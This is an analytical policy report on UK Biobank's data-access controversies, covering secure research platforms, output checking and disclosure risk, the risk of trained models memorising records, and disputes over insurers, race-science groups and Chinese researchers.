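The number of papers is a poorer measure of success than it looks. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) searched an index of research papers for 36 health datasets and compared recent output with the trend from 2014 to 2022. The number of papers naming UK Biobank in the title or abstract rose 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, compared with 1.2-fold for the median dataset. UK Biobank was one of nine datasets with growth above the forecast range and signs of mass-produced papers, possibly written with AI.

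The evidence against UK Biobank was weaker than for most of the nine. Spick and colleagues looked for words that had become much more common in titles, a sign that authors were following a template. In papers on one American mortality database, the share of titles with the word "trends" rose by 49 percentage points. No word rose by more than four points in UK Biobank titles. UK Biobank had also released new data in those years, which would lead to more legitimate papers. Many of the suspect papers used summary genetic results that anyone can download without applying, so tighter vetting would not have stopped them.

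Spick and colleagues recommend approved access together with pre-registration, in which researchers state their analysis before they see the data. UK Biobank required something similar until 2016–17, when it stopped insisting on a hypothesis in advance. That change allowed for unexpected discoveries, but it also made it easier to search the data for any publishable association.

### A comparison with the Million Veteran Program

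The Million Veteran Program, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), is larger than UK Biobank but restricts access more tightly. It holds genetic data, health records and survey answers from more than a million veterans. Researchers who want individual records need a VA appointment and a VA network account, and must work inside the VA's computing systems, according to Syracuse University's *Million Veteran Program (MVP) Research Opportunity*.

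*A million US veterans are enlisting for science, each other* (American Heart Association, 2023) reports that researchers in the Million Veteran Program had published more than 350 studies by November 2023, twelve years after the programme began. UK Biobank's users had published more than 600 by mid-2019, seven years after it opened to researchers, with half as many volunteers.

This fits the argument for wide access but cannot prove it. UK Biobank had recruited all its participants by 2010, while the American programme was still enrolling people in 2023. UK Biobank also has brain and heart scans, which attract specialists from other fields. The American count leaves out researchers outside the programme who used its data. Limited computing power may also have held the American programme back. KFF Health News' *A Million Veterans Gave DNA To Aid Health Research* explains that the VA cannot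 analyse so much genetic data on its own computers and relies on the Energy Department's supercomputers.

Even if access explains much of the gap, the comparison does not show which restriction matters, because the VA limits both who may use the records and where they may work. All of Us, another American cohort, is more open about who may use its data but still has them work in an online Researcher Workbench. It planned from the start to admit foreign researchers and companies, according to WHYY's *How should scientists’ access to health databanks be managed?* Spick and colleagues found that the number of papers naming All of Us rose 6.9-fold between 2022 and 2025. Fast growth from a low base was likely, since the workbench opened to researchers abroad only in late 2023. Still, the growth suggests that a cohort can attract many users without sending them copies of the data.

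### How use enlarges the collection

Researchers who use UK Biobank also add to it. Raw brain scans are of little use to someone like Elena Marsh, the fictional epidemiologist, who knows about noise and dementia but not image processing. A neuroimaging group at Oxford wrote software that turns the scans into measurements of the brain's structure and function, and other groups did the same for liver fat and body composition. By 2019 about a third of applicants were asking for such measurements.

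Companies have added much more, mostly by paying to analyse the stored blood. The table draws on Conroy and colleagues, UK Biobank's financial report and, for the newest project, pharmaphorum's *UK Biobank partners with industry on 'most detailed' immune map* (2026).

| Measurement | Companies involved | Scale | Release to other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomes | Regeneron, with GSK and later seven others | All 500,000 volunteers | First 50,000 in 2019 |
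| Whole genomes | Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK, Johnson & Johnson | All 500,000 volunteers | In stages from 2021 |
| Small molecules in blood | Nightingale Health | All 500,000 volunteers | Completed November 2025 |
| Proteins, first round | 12 drug companies | About 3,000 proteins in 62,000 volunteers | 2024 |
| Proteins, second round | 14 drug companies, with matching government money | Up to 5,400 proteins in 600,000 samples | From 2027 |
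| Immune cells | IMU Biosciences, Waters, Ultima Genomics | 80,000 samples | Over time |

The second protein study includes 100,000 repeat samples, taken up to 15 years after the first, which will let researchers see how a person's proteins change with age. Conroy and colleagues argue that most public funders could not afford work on this scale, and that industry is "effectively becoming a funder of UK Biobank". Each new measurement makes the collection more attractive to new users, who may bring money or results of their own.

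Companies value the samples and the long health records attached to them, but they may not have needed downloads. Four companies helped pay for the whole genomes, which never left the platform. The partners announced the immune project in October 2026, six months after UK Biobank had closed the platform. They may have agreed its terms before the platform closed, but the genome project alone shows that a company will invest in data it has to analyse on someone else's system.

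### Does early access break the equal-terms rule?

UK Biobank's rules promised access without preference or exclusivity, and the head start that sponsoring companies get conflicts with the plain wording of that promise. KMUW (2019) reported that Regeneron's scientists got an exclusive first look at the exomes under the company's deal with UK Biobank, whose executives accepted this because the deal added value to the data.

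UK Biobank responds that the advantage is short, standard and open to any sponsor. Its Access Committee has set the exclusive period at nine months for everyone who requests one. Universities can have it too. Of the 22 projects on stored samples that UK Biobank had completed or was processing by September 2025, nine came from academia and 13 from industry. The sponsor gets no special rights over the existing collection and must hand over the new data for everyone else to use.

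This is a reasonable defence. Without the sponsor, other researchers would often have waited much longer than nine months for the same measurements, or never had them. But the terms are equal only for those who can afford to measure thousands of blood samples, and nine months is long enough for a sponsor to file a patent or choose a drug target. Sponsors also influence what UK Biobank measures, and drug companies have more reason to pay for data on proteins and genomes than for better data on housing or noise. Early access is best understood as a limited exception to equal treatment, which UK Biobank makes because it brings in data that all users eventually share.

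### What the argument assumes

The case for trusting researchers with copies depends on three assumptions, and UK Biobank's record since 2012 bears on each of them.

- Approved users mostly follow the rules. Before the 2026 listings, Collins wrote of "negligible levels of improper use over 20 years".
- The contract deters most of the others. An institution that breaks it can lose access to data that, in Collins's words, are "now almost a necessity" for many researchers. The threat is strongest for institutions with long-term research plans, and weaker for an individual who expects to leave soon.
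- A leak of de-identified data does limited harm, because the records carry no names and few people would have the means or the motive to work out whom they describe.

The last assumption is especially important because there are so many users. UK Biobank supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects. Suppose, for illustration, that each project had one chance in 1,000 of leaking its copy, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999<sup>4000</sup>, or about 98%. A system can therefore leak even if almost all its users are honest. If a leaked record could seriously hurt the person it describes, there is reason to want fewer copies, however trustworthy the researchers seem.

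## The case for keeping data inside a checked environment

UK Biobank sent out thousands of copies of its data between 2012 and 2024, and its critics think it should have sent none. They think researchers should work on sensitive records only inside a secure data environment, and that someone else should inspect every result before it leaves. UK Biobank mostly adopted the first rule in 2024, when it made its platform the default. It did not check outputs, and people still disagree about whether it can do so well for thousands of users.

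### Who makes the case, and why

medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of NHS records, has pressed UK Biobank about its safeguards since 2023. It does not want the project to close. In a letter to UK Biobank's leaders, medConfidential (2025) called the collection "a unique resource" and supported the end of downloads, but doubted that the platform was a proper secure environment. It quoted some of UK Biobank's own users, who had warned that "a nefarious user could trivially export data from RAP in several different ways". RAP is the platform, and the users added that UK Biobank's access team had confirmed the problem. medConfidential dated its letter 15 April 2025, a year almost to the day before UK Biobank learned that sellers were offering its records online.

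*Trust without safeguards*, published in the BMJ in May 2026, makes a more general version of the argument. It starts from the premise that "researchers are not experts in disclosure risk". An epidemiologist may know that her statistics are right without knowing whether a stranger could combine them with another table to identify someone. The article therefore argues that data services should separate access to the data from the release of results, and put an independent reviewer in charge of release. It describes UK Biobank as an outlier because downloads, and the exemptions that followed, left confidentiality to individual researchers.

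Ben Goldacre, an Oxford doctor and researcher, had reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 review for the government. He recommended that shared secure environments become the normal place to analyse NHS patient records, with an exception for patients who had consented to their data going elsewhere. UK Biobank could argue that the exception covered its downloads, because its volunteers had consented to researchers using their records.

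medConfidential often attacks Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national research institute, but the two agree about outputs. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* credits the platform with improving the setting researchers work in, but finds that UK Biobank's control of outputs "lagged behind best practice". Most of the secure environments for health data already had an airlock.

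A closed environment also protects against honest mistakes. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers have accidentally uploaded volunteers' records along with it. UK Biobank's inquiry pointed out that this can't happen if the researcher has no data file to upload. Bans are also more effective in a closed environment. If UK Biobank shuts a university out of the platform, the university's researchers lose access to the data at once. If they have already downloaded files, UK Biobank can only ask the university to delete them.

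Some of the criticism may rely a little on hindsight. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords in April 2026 that UK Biobank "was at the forefront of protection" when it started (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026). *Trust without safeguards* counters that British data services have accepted the need for output checks for more than two decades. Both could be right about 2012, since few of those services had to reach researchers worldwide. UK Biobank's approach after 2021 is harder to excuse, because it had a platform by then and still let results out unchecked.

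### How output checking works

Suppose Elena Marsh, the fictional epidemiologist who studies noise and dementia, wants to take a table of results out of a checked environment for a paper. She puts the file in a holding area and explains what each figure means and how many people it covers. A reviewer then checks the file.

The reviewer looks for small counts, because a reader may be able to recognise someone in a cell of one or two people. Many environments set a minimum, such as ten. Suppose Marsh has counted dementia cases in three districts and found 14, 3 and 22, a total of 39. She could merge districts or cover more years until every count is large enough. She could also suppress the 3 by leaving that cell blank, but if she still printed the total, a reader could subtract 14 and 22 from 39 to recover it. UK Biobank's guidance is to leave suppressed counts out of totals as well, so Marsh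 would print a total of 36.

She might instead round her counts to the nearest five, which gives 15, 5 and 20. According to the guidance, totals should use the rounded values, so she would print 40. The exact total would help a reader work out the original counts.

Some results expose individuals even when they contain no small counts. The highest blood pressure in a study is one person's reading. A scatter plot usually has a dot for every volunteer, and a spreadsheet can contain the original records on a hidden sheet or behind a chart. A human reviewer can look for these problems and ask the researcher why she needs the file. If the file fails the review, she changes it and submits it again.

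UK Biobank left researchers to apply such steps themselves, and its guidance on small numbers was less strict than an airlock would be. UK Biobank told researchers to "limit the amount of individual participant level data which is published" rather than to publish none.

### Two harmless tables that expose one person

Reviewers also have to consider what a reader could learn by combining several results. Suppose Marsh publishes a table about women in one town who smoked when they joined UK Biobank. For a second paper, she excludes the one woman in the group who had a stroke in 2015, in case the stroke affected the results, and says so in a note.

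| Group | Women | Women with dementia |
|---|---|---|
| First paper: all smokers | 340 | 12 |
| Second paper: without the woman who had a stroke in 2015 | 339 | 11 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Both tables meet a minimum count of ten. But a neighbour of Margaret Hill, the invented volunteer, may know that she took part, smoked and had a stroke that year. The neighbour could then learn that Margaret has dementia by subtracting one table from the other, a method statisticians call differencing.

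Rounding to the nearest five would protect Margaret, because 12 and 11 both become 10. It would not protect her if the counts were 13 and 12, which become 15 and 10. A neighbour who knew Marsh had removed only one woman could then tell that the woman had dementia.

The two tables might come from different research groups, years apart, and a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason to stop it. UK Biobank's researchers have produced more than 20,000 publications, or about 200 million possible pairs. Nobody could compare them all by hand, though software that kept a record of past releases could at least search for tables about nearly the same participants.

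Another defence is to add a small random amount to each count, so that subtraction no longer gives a reliable answer. Differential privacy is a mathematical version of this idea that limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of each possible published result. The added randomness makes results less accurate. An error of three hardly matters in a count of 4,000, but it could ruin a study of a disease with 12 cases. UK Biobank's inquiry listed differential privacy among the methods for outside researchers to assess.

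### Environments that already check outputs

Genomics England, a government-owned company, holds genomes and health records from NHS patients. According to its *Privacy notice*, one reason it uses personal data is to give other research institutions and businesses access to its research environment. An independent committee reviews who may have access, and approved researchers can use the data only inside the environment, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Genomics*. Researchers must export their results through an airlock.

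Even so, Genomics England relies partly on trust. Its rules, set out in *Data security*, forbid researchers to share login details, take screenshots of the environment or "otherwise shortcut the Airlock". It needs the rule about screenshots because no airlock can stop someone from photographing a screen. But stealing a large dataset this way would be slow. At 50 rows to a screen, it would take 10,000 pictures to copy a few columns of data on 500,000 people. A script could speed this up, but that much scrolling should show up in the logs.

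Our Future Health, a newer British study that plans to recruit up to five million volunteers, has its staff review every export request by hand. *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers' data safe* explains that reviewers check whether the findings fit the aims of the study, then check that the files contain findings and not the data itself. Adam Steventon, the study's chief data officer, also describes the reviewers as a support team for researchers. This support probably saves work, since researchers who understand why a table failed are less likely to submit another like it.

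OpenSAFELY, which Goldacre's team helped to build during the pandemic, keeps researchers further from the data. They write their programs using made-up records, and the platform runs the programs on real records from GPs. The researchers never see a patient's record, so they can't photograph one. medConfidential's *Annex 4* describes OpenSAFELY as trustworthy, and contrasts it with UK Biobank, which had a research environment "seemingly without output checking" and no independent assessment against the Five Safes. The method works well for questions about coded records that a researcher can specify in advance, but it would be awkward for someone who has to look at brain scans to find out why a measurement has gone wrong.

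### What checking would cost UK Biobank

The main argument against copying these systems is scale, based on UK Biobank's estimate that manual checks would need more than 80 full-time staff. The inquiry did not show how UK Biobank reached that number, but a rough calculation helps in judging it. Researchers published about 5,000 papers in the year before February 2026. If 80 people each worked 220 days a year, they would have about three and a half days for each paper. That is generous for checking one final set of tables, but less so if researchers export drafts and charts throughout a project.

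If each reviewer cost £50,000 a year, the total would be £4 million, or about £1,000 for each of the 3,800 projects under way in 2025. A drug company could easily afford this. It would be a serious cost for the teams in poorer countries that have needed grants of about $650 to cover their access fees, unless UK Biobank subsidised them.

The issue in *Trust without safeguards* is whether an organisation can claim to run a secure research environment without showing that it has the controls to match. On that view, the expense of checking might justify admitting fewer users or raising more money, but it does not make an unchecked platform secure. The workload could also fall, because researchers can read their draft results on the platform and would probably export far fewer files if they had to wait for each one.

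UK Biobank also had some money for checks before the listings appeared. In the second half of 2024, Wellcome gave it a grant that covered developing automated output checking, computing credits for researchers and extra platform costs. UK Biobank did not invite bids for the system until February 2026, so cost was not the only cause of the delay.

Computing charges are harder for the critics to answer. A university that already owns powerful computers can analyse a downloaded copy at little extra cost, but it has to pay for what it uses on the platform. The company that hosts the platform donates storage credits to UK Biobank, but training an AI model on thousands of scans can take months of computing. Everyone using a shared platform also has to stop work when it closes, as happened in April 2026.

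UK Biobank had already exempted about 200 institutions from its ban on downloads because imaging researchers complained that tools were missing. medConfidential objects that UK Biobank has not published the list of exempt institutions, and wonders whether anyone who wants an exemption can get one. That suspicion probably goes too far, because the tools really were missing, but 200 institutions are a lot for what UK Biobank calls "very limited exceptions".

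Volunteers cannot easily check which projects hold data outside the platform. medConfidential's *Annex 4B* (2026) asks UK Biobank to state on its public list of projects which work only on the platform and which received data on their own premises. UK Biobank must know this already to enforce its contracts, so it could publish the information with little extra work. Outsiders could then see how many exempted copies there were and whether the number was falling, though the copies themselves would be no safer.

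### Whether software can do the checking

UK Biobank plans to let software clear most files and to send only the unclear ones to a person. In its tender, it observed that existing manual systems are costly and "do not provide a failsafe". That is a fair point, because a reviewer who has already read 30 regression tables that day may well miss a problem in the next one, while software applies the same rule every time.

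But UK Biobank describes its system as the first of its kind, so nobody yet knows how often it will fail. Software should easily catch a file with half a million rows or a column of volunteers' codes, but disguised data are harder to catch. UK Biobank believes that the people behind the April 2026 listings got past a block on the original files by modifying the records before exporting them. Someone facing an automated check could split the records into hundreds of small tables, or store the numbers as the colours of dots in a picture. If the software blocked one version, they could alter it and try again.

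A human reviewer might miss the picture too, but could ask why a dementia study needs to export 600 small tables. A program that scores each file separately may not flag the export. It could also pass both of Marsh's tables about the smokers, since neither is a problem on its own.

The software is not independent of UK Biobank either. Researchers with deadlines will press UK Biobank to loosen the thresholds, and volunteers will have no way of knowing if it does. Outside reviewers could inspect a random sample of the files that the software has passed. If they found participant-level data in two of 1,000 files, UK Biobank could publish that error rate and would have a reason to change the rules.

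UK Biobank's inquiry was more confident, concluding that once output checks are in place, manual or automatic, a repeat of the April 2026 exports "should no longer be possible". This is plausible for plain tables like the ones the sellers advertised, but too strong as a general promise. An airlock reduces the need for trust, but an approved user can still read the data and remember it. A contribution to *Nature*, quoted in *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), supports remote analysis but warns that it "cannot fully prevent misuse of data by authorized users". The contribution calls for an international agreement that combines real-time auditing with legal accountability and proportionate penalties.

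### Trained models as outputs

AI models are among the hardest outputs to check. Some simple kinds contain their training data. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes a prediction by finding the most similar past cases, so it has to store those cases. If Marsh exported such a model, she would also export volunteers' records.

A neural network's weights can preserve parts of the individual records it was trained on. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini got GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text, some containing names and phone numbers. UK Biobank's inquiry saw a similar danger in models trained on volunteers' records and asked for a faster review of the problem.

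An output checker cannot read a file of model weights as they would read a table. They could give the model most of a volunteer's record and see whether it fills in the rest correctly. A correct answer would be a reason to block the export, but a wrong one would be only weak evidence that the model is safe to release, because someone else might later think of a better prompt. A large training set does not rule out the risk either, since a model trained on 500,000 people's records might still memorise an unusual one.

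medConfidential's solution is to keep the model inside. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers can train and test a model in the secure environment, find out what it has learned, and then publish that knowledge without releasing the model. Its example of a good output comes from the RECOVERY trial, which showed that the drug dexamethasone helped certain groups of Covid patients. Other doctors could read that finding, test it and challenge it. medConfidential accepts that explaining a model takes extra computing, but says it takes less than training the model did.

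This is a good rule when the model is only a means to a scientific finding. If Marsh trains a model to learn which kinds of noise matter most, she can publish the answer and leave the model behind. The rule is much less useful when the model is the product. Hospitals examine new patients with software developed using UK Biobank's heart scans, and a paper about the software could not replace it. They could send their scans to a model held inside the environment, but then a closure like the one in April 2026 would interrupt patient care.

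medConfidential also objects to what researchers say about models that have not left. Its example is Foresight, an AI model trained on NHS records from 57 million people. By medConfidential's account, the team had not asked to take any results out of NHS England's environment before a pause for breaking the rules halted the project, yet a press release had already advertised the model's success. medConfidential wants to know what the claims were based on. A general statement that a model works is unlikely to expose a patient. However, nobody outside can test the statement if the evidence for it has never been through the airlock, and figures that researchers quote from memory have escaped the check altogether.

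### What the government now expects

The government's July 2026 guidance supports the critics on where researchers should work. It applies to government-funded holders of human genomic data, including UK Biobank. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's outline, the guidance covers how these holders should decide on applications, how researchers should access the data, and what to consider when an application comes from outside the UK. It also refers holders to existing requirements on cyber security and staff vetting. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) adds that the government expects major holders to use secure data environments, control access from abroad and base their safeguards on the Five Safes.

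These expectations are not a new law, but a data holder that depends on public money has good reason to meet them. They are also too narrow, because guidance on genomic data would not cover a collection of hospital records with no genetic data, which would carry much the same risk of export. UK Biobank never let whole genomes off its platform, and the first listing it investigated in April 2026 advertised tables of health records.

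The Health Research Authority, which oversees the ethical review of health research in England, welcomed the guidance. Jonathan Fennelly-Barnwell, its interim director of approvals, described output controls as one part of a wider system that also needs openness, public involvement and an organisation responsible for each study. An airlock alone can't ensure that research is acceptable. An insurer's table of average disease risk by occupation might identify nobody and pass every disclosure test, but many volunteers would still object to it.

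## The case for limiting who may use the data and for what

Some critics think UK Biobank's main weakness is its choice of who may use the data and for what, which neither a secure platform nor an airlock can improve.

UK Biobank can fail either by approving a use that many volunteers would reject or by missing a use that it never approved. Its inquiry lists institutions that "should not have been approved in the first place" separately from researchers who use the data for something outside their approved project. Better monitoring would not stop a use that a committee knowingly approved. That would take a stricter committee, which still could not stop a user who never applied. In each of the three disputes that newspapers raised between 2023 and 2025, it matters which failure they were alleging.

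### Insurance companies

On 12 November 2023 The Observer reported that UK Biobank had given data to insurance companies several times between 2020 and 2023. According to Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge* (2023), the newspaper also found that until February 2006 UK Biobank's website said insurers would not see individual results, "nor will they be allowed access to anonymised data". The software company Syrenis names three users of the data: ReMark International, a consultancy for insurers; Lydia.ai, which produces "health scores" that help insurers set prices; and Club Vita, which supplies insurers with data about illness.

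UK Biobank did not deny that insurers had used the data, but said it had revised the promise before main recruitment began in 2007 and that volunteers had agreed to commercial use of de-identified data. Collins, its chief executive, said that an expert committee with independent ethics advice had decided on these applications, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies*. UK Biobank had therefore approved the use deliberately, and the dispute was over whether it should have.

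The answer depends partly on what UK Biobank had told its volunteers. In a parliamentary answer later that month, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2023), Viscount Camrose said that UK Biobank had assured recruits it would not share identifiable data with any organisation, including insurers. Their leaflets also said that industry researchers could use de-identified data. UK Biobank kept to both statements. But its original promise had also covered anonymised data, and someone who had followed the public debate before 2006 could easily have joined without noticing the change. Yves Moreau, an expert in genetics and AI, told The Observer that the sharing looked like a "serious and disturbing breach of trust".

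Metcalf and Sadowski, in *Asserting the public interest in health data* (2024), argue that consent and de-identification leave much of the problem unsolved, because insurers profit partly by avoiding people who are likely to cost them money. If an insurer learned from UK Biobank that people who walk slowly in their fifties tend to fall ill sooner, it could charge more to customers whose fitness trackers show a slow pace. Those customers may never have joined UK Biobank, and the insurer would not need to re-identify anyone who had.

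UK Biobank had already said it was "virtually impossible" to see how an application from the tobacco industry could meet its requirements. Metcalf and Sadowski quote this from a guide since removed from its website. Studies of smoking are health research, but tobacco companies had used work on the genetics of lung cancer to distract from the harm their products did. Metcalf and Sadowski use the example to show that a project can concern health and still fail a public-interest test because of who wants the results and why. They don't accuse insurers of the same deception as the tobacco companies.

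There is a reasonable case for giving insurers access. UK Biobank thought they might do valid research on the risk of disease, and it required them to publish their findings like everyone else. Excluding insurers would mainly stop them from choosing the questions and fitting their own models to individual records, since they could still read other people's papers. That protection is modest, but it would prevent little research because few insurers applied.

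In January 2025, after consulting its ethics advisers and its participant panel, UK Biobank's Access Committee decided to stop approving applications from insurance companies, according to UK Biobank's *Participant newsletter 2024/25*. The effect depends on whether the committee treats firms that serve insurers as insurance companies, since all three firms that Syrenis names are of that kind.

### Claims about race and intelligence

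On 17 October 2024 The Guardian reported that members of a "race science" network had said on undercover film that they had obtained UK Biobank data. The anti-racism group Hope Not Hate made the recordings, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank refutes claim that ‘race science’ group accessed data* (2024). Hope Not Hate said that two companies had access: the Human Diversity Foundation, which it describes as a scientific racism company, and Heliospect, whose founder created a service that predicts the IQ of IVF embryos.

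UK Biobank replied that it had never approved any of the people The Guardian named. It had blocked the foundation's researchers, including a man named Kirkegaard, because it did not consider them bona fide. Its analysts read part of the transcript and noticed that the speakers mentioned a type of file UK Biobank does not use. They concluded the group was most likely talking about summary results, which anyone can download. An outside search of the internet and dark web found no sign that unapproved researchers had the records. UK Biobank asked for the full video and transcript, but says The Guardian refused to share them.

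UK Biobank's explanation is plausible, especially because Kirkegaard had previously claimed to have access while he was still trying to get it. But it is not conclusive, because UK Biobank had sent copies of its data to thousands of projects by then, and a web search would not find a copy that one researcher had privately passed to another.

If the group did use summary results, stricter vetting would not have stopped it. UK Biobank bans "race science" because it thinks findings should not "perpetuate stereotypes about certain groups", but it can enforce that ban only against researchers who have signed its contract, not against someone who downloads a published table. It controls who sees the individual records, but it also requires researchers to publish their findings, so it cannot control who uses them.

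Heliospect, which UK Biobank did not mention in its statement, raises a different problem. If Hope Not Hate is right that the company had access to the data, the issue is whether UK Biobank should have allowed it. A committee could defend research that predicts disease in embryos, but it would struggle to explain why predicting their IQ is health research. medConfidential's *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026) accuses UK Biobank of giving data to "a project run by eugenicists". It adds that the user was a company incorporated in Wyoming, where the public cannot look up who owns a company.

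### What the public-interest test can judge

UK Biobank itself decides whether a proposed use of its data is "health-related research in the public interest". The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* explains that research ethics committees scrutinise how a biobank is designed and run, and that researchers then apply directly to the biobank.

medConfidential doubts that UK Biobank asks enough to decide well. Applications for NHS England's data can run to tens of pages. UK Biobank's public application form was three and a half pages long before 2025 and is now one page. Applicants confirm that they intend to do health-related research by choosing "Yes" or "Not Sure", and the form defines such research as any that "ultimately aims to improve human health". medConfidential argues that a committee cannot consider facts that nobody asked for. UK Biobank does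 look beyond the form, since it checks applicants' backgrounds and past research. But the definition is so wide that a cancer charity, an insurer and an embryo-screening company could all honestly answer yes.

The first approved project that medConfidential looked at belonged to a company, Flying Troika. On its website, the company described itself as an AI research lab, advertised work in finance and insurance, and listed offices in 13 cities, misspelling the names of two. medConfidential found that it had two employees and a registered office at a house in California. A tiny company can do good research, and medConfidential did not find evidence of misuse. But a reviewer who read the website would have had good reason to ask what the company wanted the data for, and medConfidential could not tell whether anyone had asked.

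It is hard to tell how many projects the test stops. UK Biobank blocks some people, such as Kirkegaard, because it does not consider them bona fide, and others may not apply because they know the rules. According to UK Biobank's inquiry report, the committee refers "some applications" to the ethics advisers or the participant panel, but the report gives no figures for referrals or refusals. If UK Biobank published yearly counts of both, with reasons, volunteers could see how much difference the test makes.

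The test is harder to apply to exploratory projects. If a team proposes to search the whole genome for anything linked to ageing, reviewers cannot know what it will find or who will benefit. They can still ask who is paying, who will own the results and what the team hopes to sell.

UK Biobank judged tobacco companies, and later insurers, by the type of applicant rather than the merits of each proposal. Such rules are crude, but volunteers can understand them and applicants can predict how they will apply. They work less well for a start-up that has not decided on its product. medConfidential thinks much of the recent growth in registrations comes from AI companies and "longevity" companies, which hope to extend human life.

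Some approved purposes are probably harmless but still not what volunteers had in mind. medConfidential gives the example of a project that used the data to teach undergraduates in China. A volunteer who gave blood to help cure cancer might be surprised by that, though UK Biobank could argue that it was helping to train future health researchers. Volunteers also could not always find out what had been approved, because, according to medConfidential, UK Biobank kept approving projects between July 2024 and mid-2025 without adding them to its public list.

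Even a good decision to grant access can't guarantee how researchers will later use the data. In its inquiry, UK Biobank acknowledged that some researchers had used the data for purposes that would not count as health research. After an outcry over a study of the genetics of income, it emailed all its users to remind them that their work had to be in the public interest. Such a reminder may clear up misunderstandings, but it won't deter researchers who are ignoring the rules.

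### Researchers in China and GP records

The third dispute began on 15 April 2025, when The Guardian reported that researchers in China would be able to use the GP records of UK Biobank's half a million volunteers. Wes Streeting, the health secretary, had approved the transfer of the records the previous October despite objections from some GPs, according to The Independent. One in five successful applications to UK Biobank came from China, as BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* recalls. The Guardian's unnamed intelligence sources warned that health data "can be useful in espionage if anonymisation can be broken", a remark quoted by Armstrong (2025), in *Why are concerns being raised about the security of GP patient records?*

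The report described a plan that was still some way from taking effect. The government formally approved it only in February 2026. Even then, researchers could not have the records until the Department of Health and Social Care had approved the platform's security, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026). UK Biobank closed the platform two months later, so the new records had not reached researchers in China or anywhere else.

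UK Biobank had already released an older set of coded GP records covering about 230,000 volunteers. medConfidential asked whether any of these had gone to China. Chinese institutions applied on the same terms as everyone else, so some probably had.

UK Biobank openly defended Chinese access, which it had held the 2019 meeting in Beijing to encourage. It said it followed official guidance on sanctions and would act if government policy changed. Wellcome and the Medical Research Council publicly supported UK Biobank. Nicola Perrin, a UK Biobank board member, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to China being approved to access UK Biobank GP records* that researchers would be able to use the GP records only on the platform.

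The sharpest disagreement was about BGI, a large Chinese genetics organisation. Some of its subsidiaries are on a US trade list, so American companies need a licence to deal with them. UK Biobank said that the subsidiary with access to its data was not on any American, British or EU sanctions list. medConfidential says that UK Biobank supplied data to an organisation after it had been sanctioned, and that its checks go no further than the applicant's country. UK Biobank says its checks do cover the applicant and its institution. But checking one subsidiary gives little reassurance if the concern is that the parent organisation could get the data from it.

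### Whether to exclude whole countries

Those who want to exclude some countries can give three main reasons. The first is that a foreign intelligence service might re-identify a minister or a soldier and learn about an illness. The second is that UK Biobank's contract is harder to enforce abroad. Junade Ali, a security expert at the Institution of Engineering and Technology, told the Science Media Centre that it was unclear how far people outside the reach of British law could undo the anonymisation. The third, raised by medConfidential, is that the NHS could pay high prices for treatments that other countries develop from its patients' records.

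The economic worry is a weak reason to single out China, because medConfidential's own example of an expensive drug, the cystic fibrosis treatment Kaftrio, comes from an American company. The other two reasons are stronger, particularly for data that researchers have already downloaded.

UK Biobank's defenders reply that researchers' nationality is a poor guide to their conduct. Jane, a member of its participant panel, had been uneasy about the number of Chinese applications. She came to think it would be "petty and discriminatory" to reject people for their nationality alone, because researchers had to publish their results and could not see who the volunteers were. UK Biobank chose to publish her comments, so they are weak evidence of what volunteers in general think. After the reports about China, 166 volunteers withdrew.

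A ban would also affect British science. Collins wrote in 2025 that several thousand people in China were using the data and that many of them worked with British universities, including Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh. He also said UK Biobank's openness had encouraged a large Chinese study, the China Kadoorie Biobank, to share its data more widely. If Britain shut Chinese researchers out, China might do the same to British researchers. *Genomic data as a national strategic resource* describes how China, the US and the EU are already changing their genomic data policies in ways that threaten international sharing.

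John Hardy, a dementia researcher at University College London, thought it unfortunate that Americans and Chinese were the main users of UK Biobank's data, but he blamed the paperwork and costs that held British researchers back. On that view, the remedy is to help British teams get access rather than exclude foreign ones.

A country rule would also be hard to apply, because an applicant's address doesn't always show who runs the company or where its staff work. medConfidential says that UK Biobank accepted TikTok as an American applicant, although the company named was registered in the Cayman Islands and its staff worked in China. It also says it warned UK Biobank in 2023 about a US shell company run by Russian nationals.

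In the Commons on 23 April 2026, after sellers offered volunteers' records on a Chinese website, the Reform MP Richard Tice called the episode "essentially a China data theft" and asked UK Biobank to exclude Chinese researchers (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, refused to support a ban. He said that thousands of Chinese researchers had used the data "safely and securely" since 2012, and that UK Biobank had previously suspended Yale University for misuse.

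Yale's case shows that Chinese institutions are not the only ones that break the rules. But Murray could not have known that the Chinese researchers had all been careful, since nobody had checked what they did with their downloaded copies. He assured MPs that no institutions in Russia, Iran or North Korea had access. Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative MP, also asked how likely it was that the Chinese state now had the full dataset, but Murray did not answer.

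In the Lords five days later, the main opposition speakers put less emphasis on who had access. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that, by Murray's own account, an accredited organisation had made a "legitimate download". He concluded that data this sensitive needed "hard, technical barriers", as Parallel Parliament records. The Conservative Lord Markham agreed about the barriers but also wanted the government to reconsider a register of hostile actors that target critical sectors such as health. The government had already rejected a Conservative amendment that would have required one.

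Such a register could be more precise than a ban on a country, and UK Biobank would need the help. It can check names with sanctions software, but it has no intelligence service to tell it which hospital or company might pass data to a foreign state. In 2025 it said it followed the government's guidance on who could have access. In 2026 Murray told MPs that UK Biobank was an independent charity with a strict accreditation process. The government and UK Biobank were each relying partly on the other to decide which institutions were too risky.

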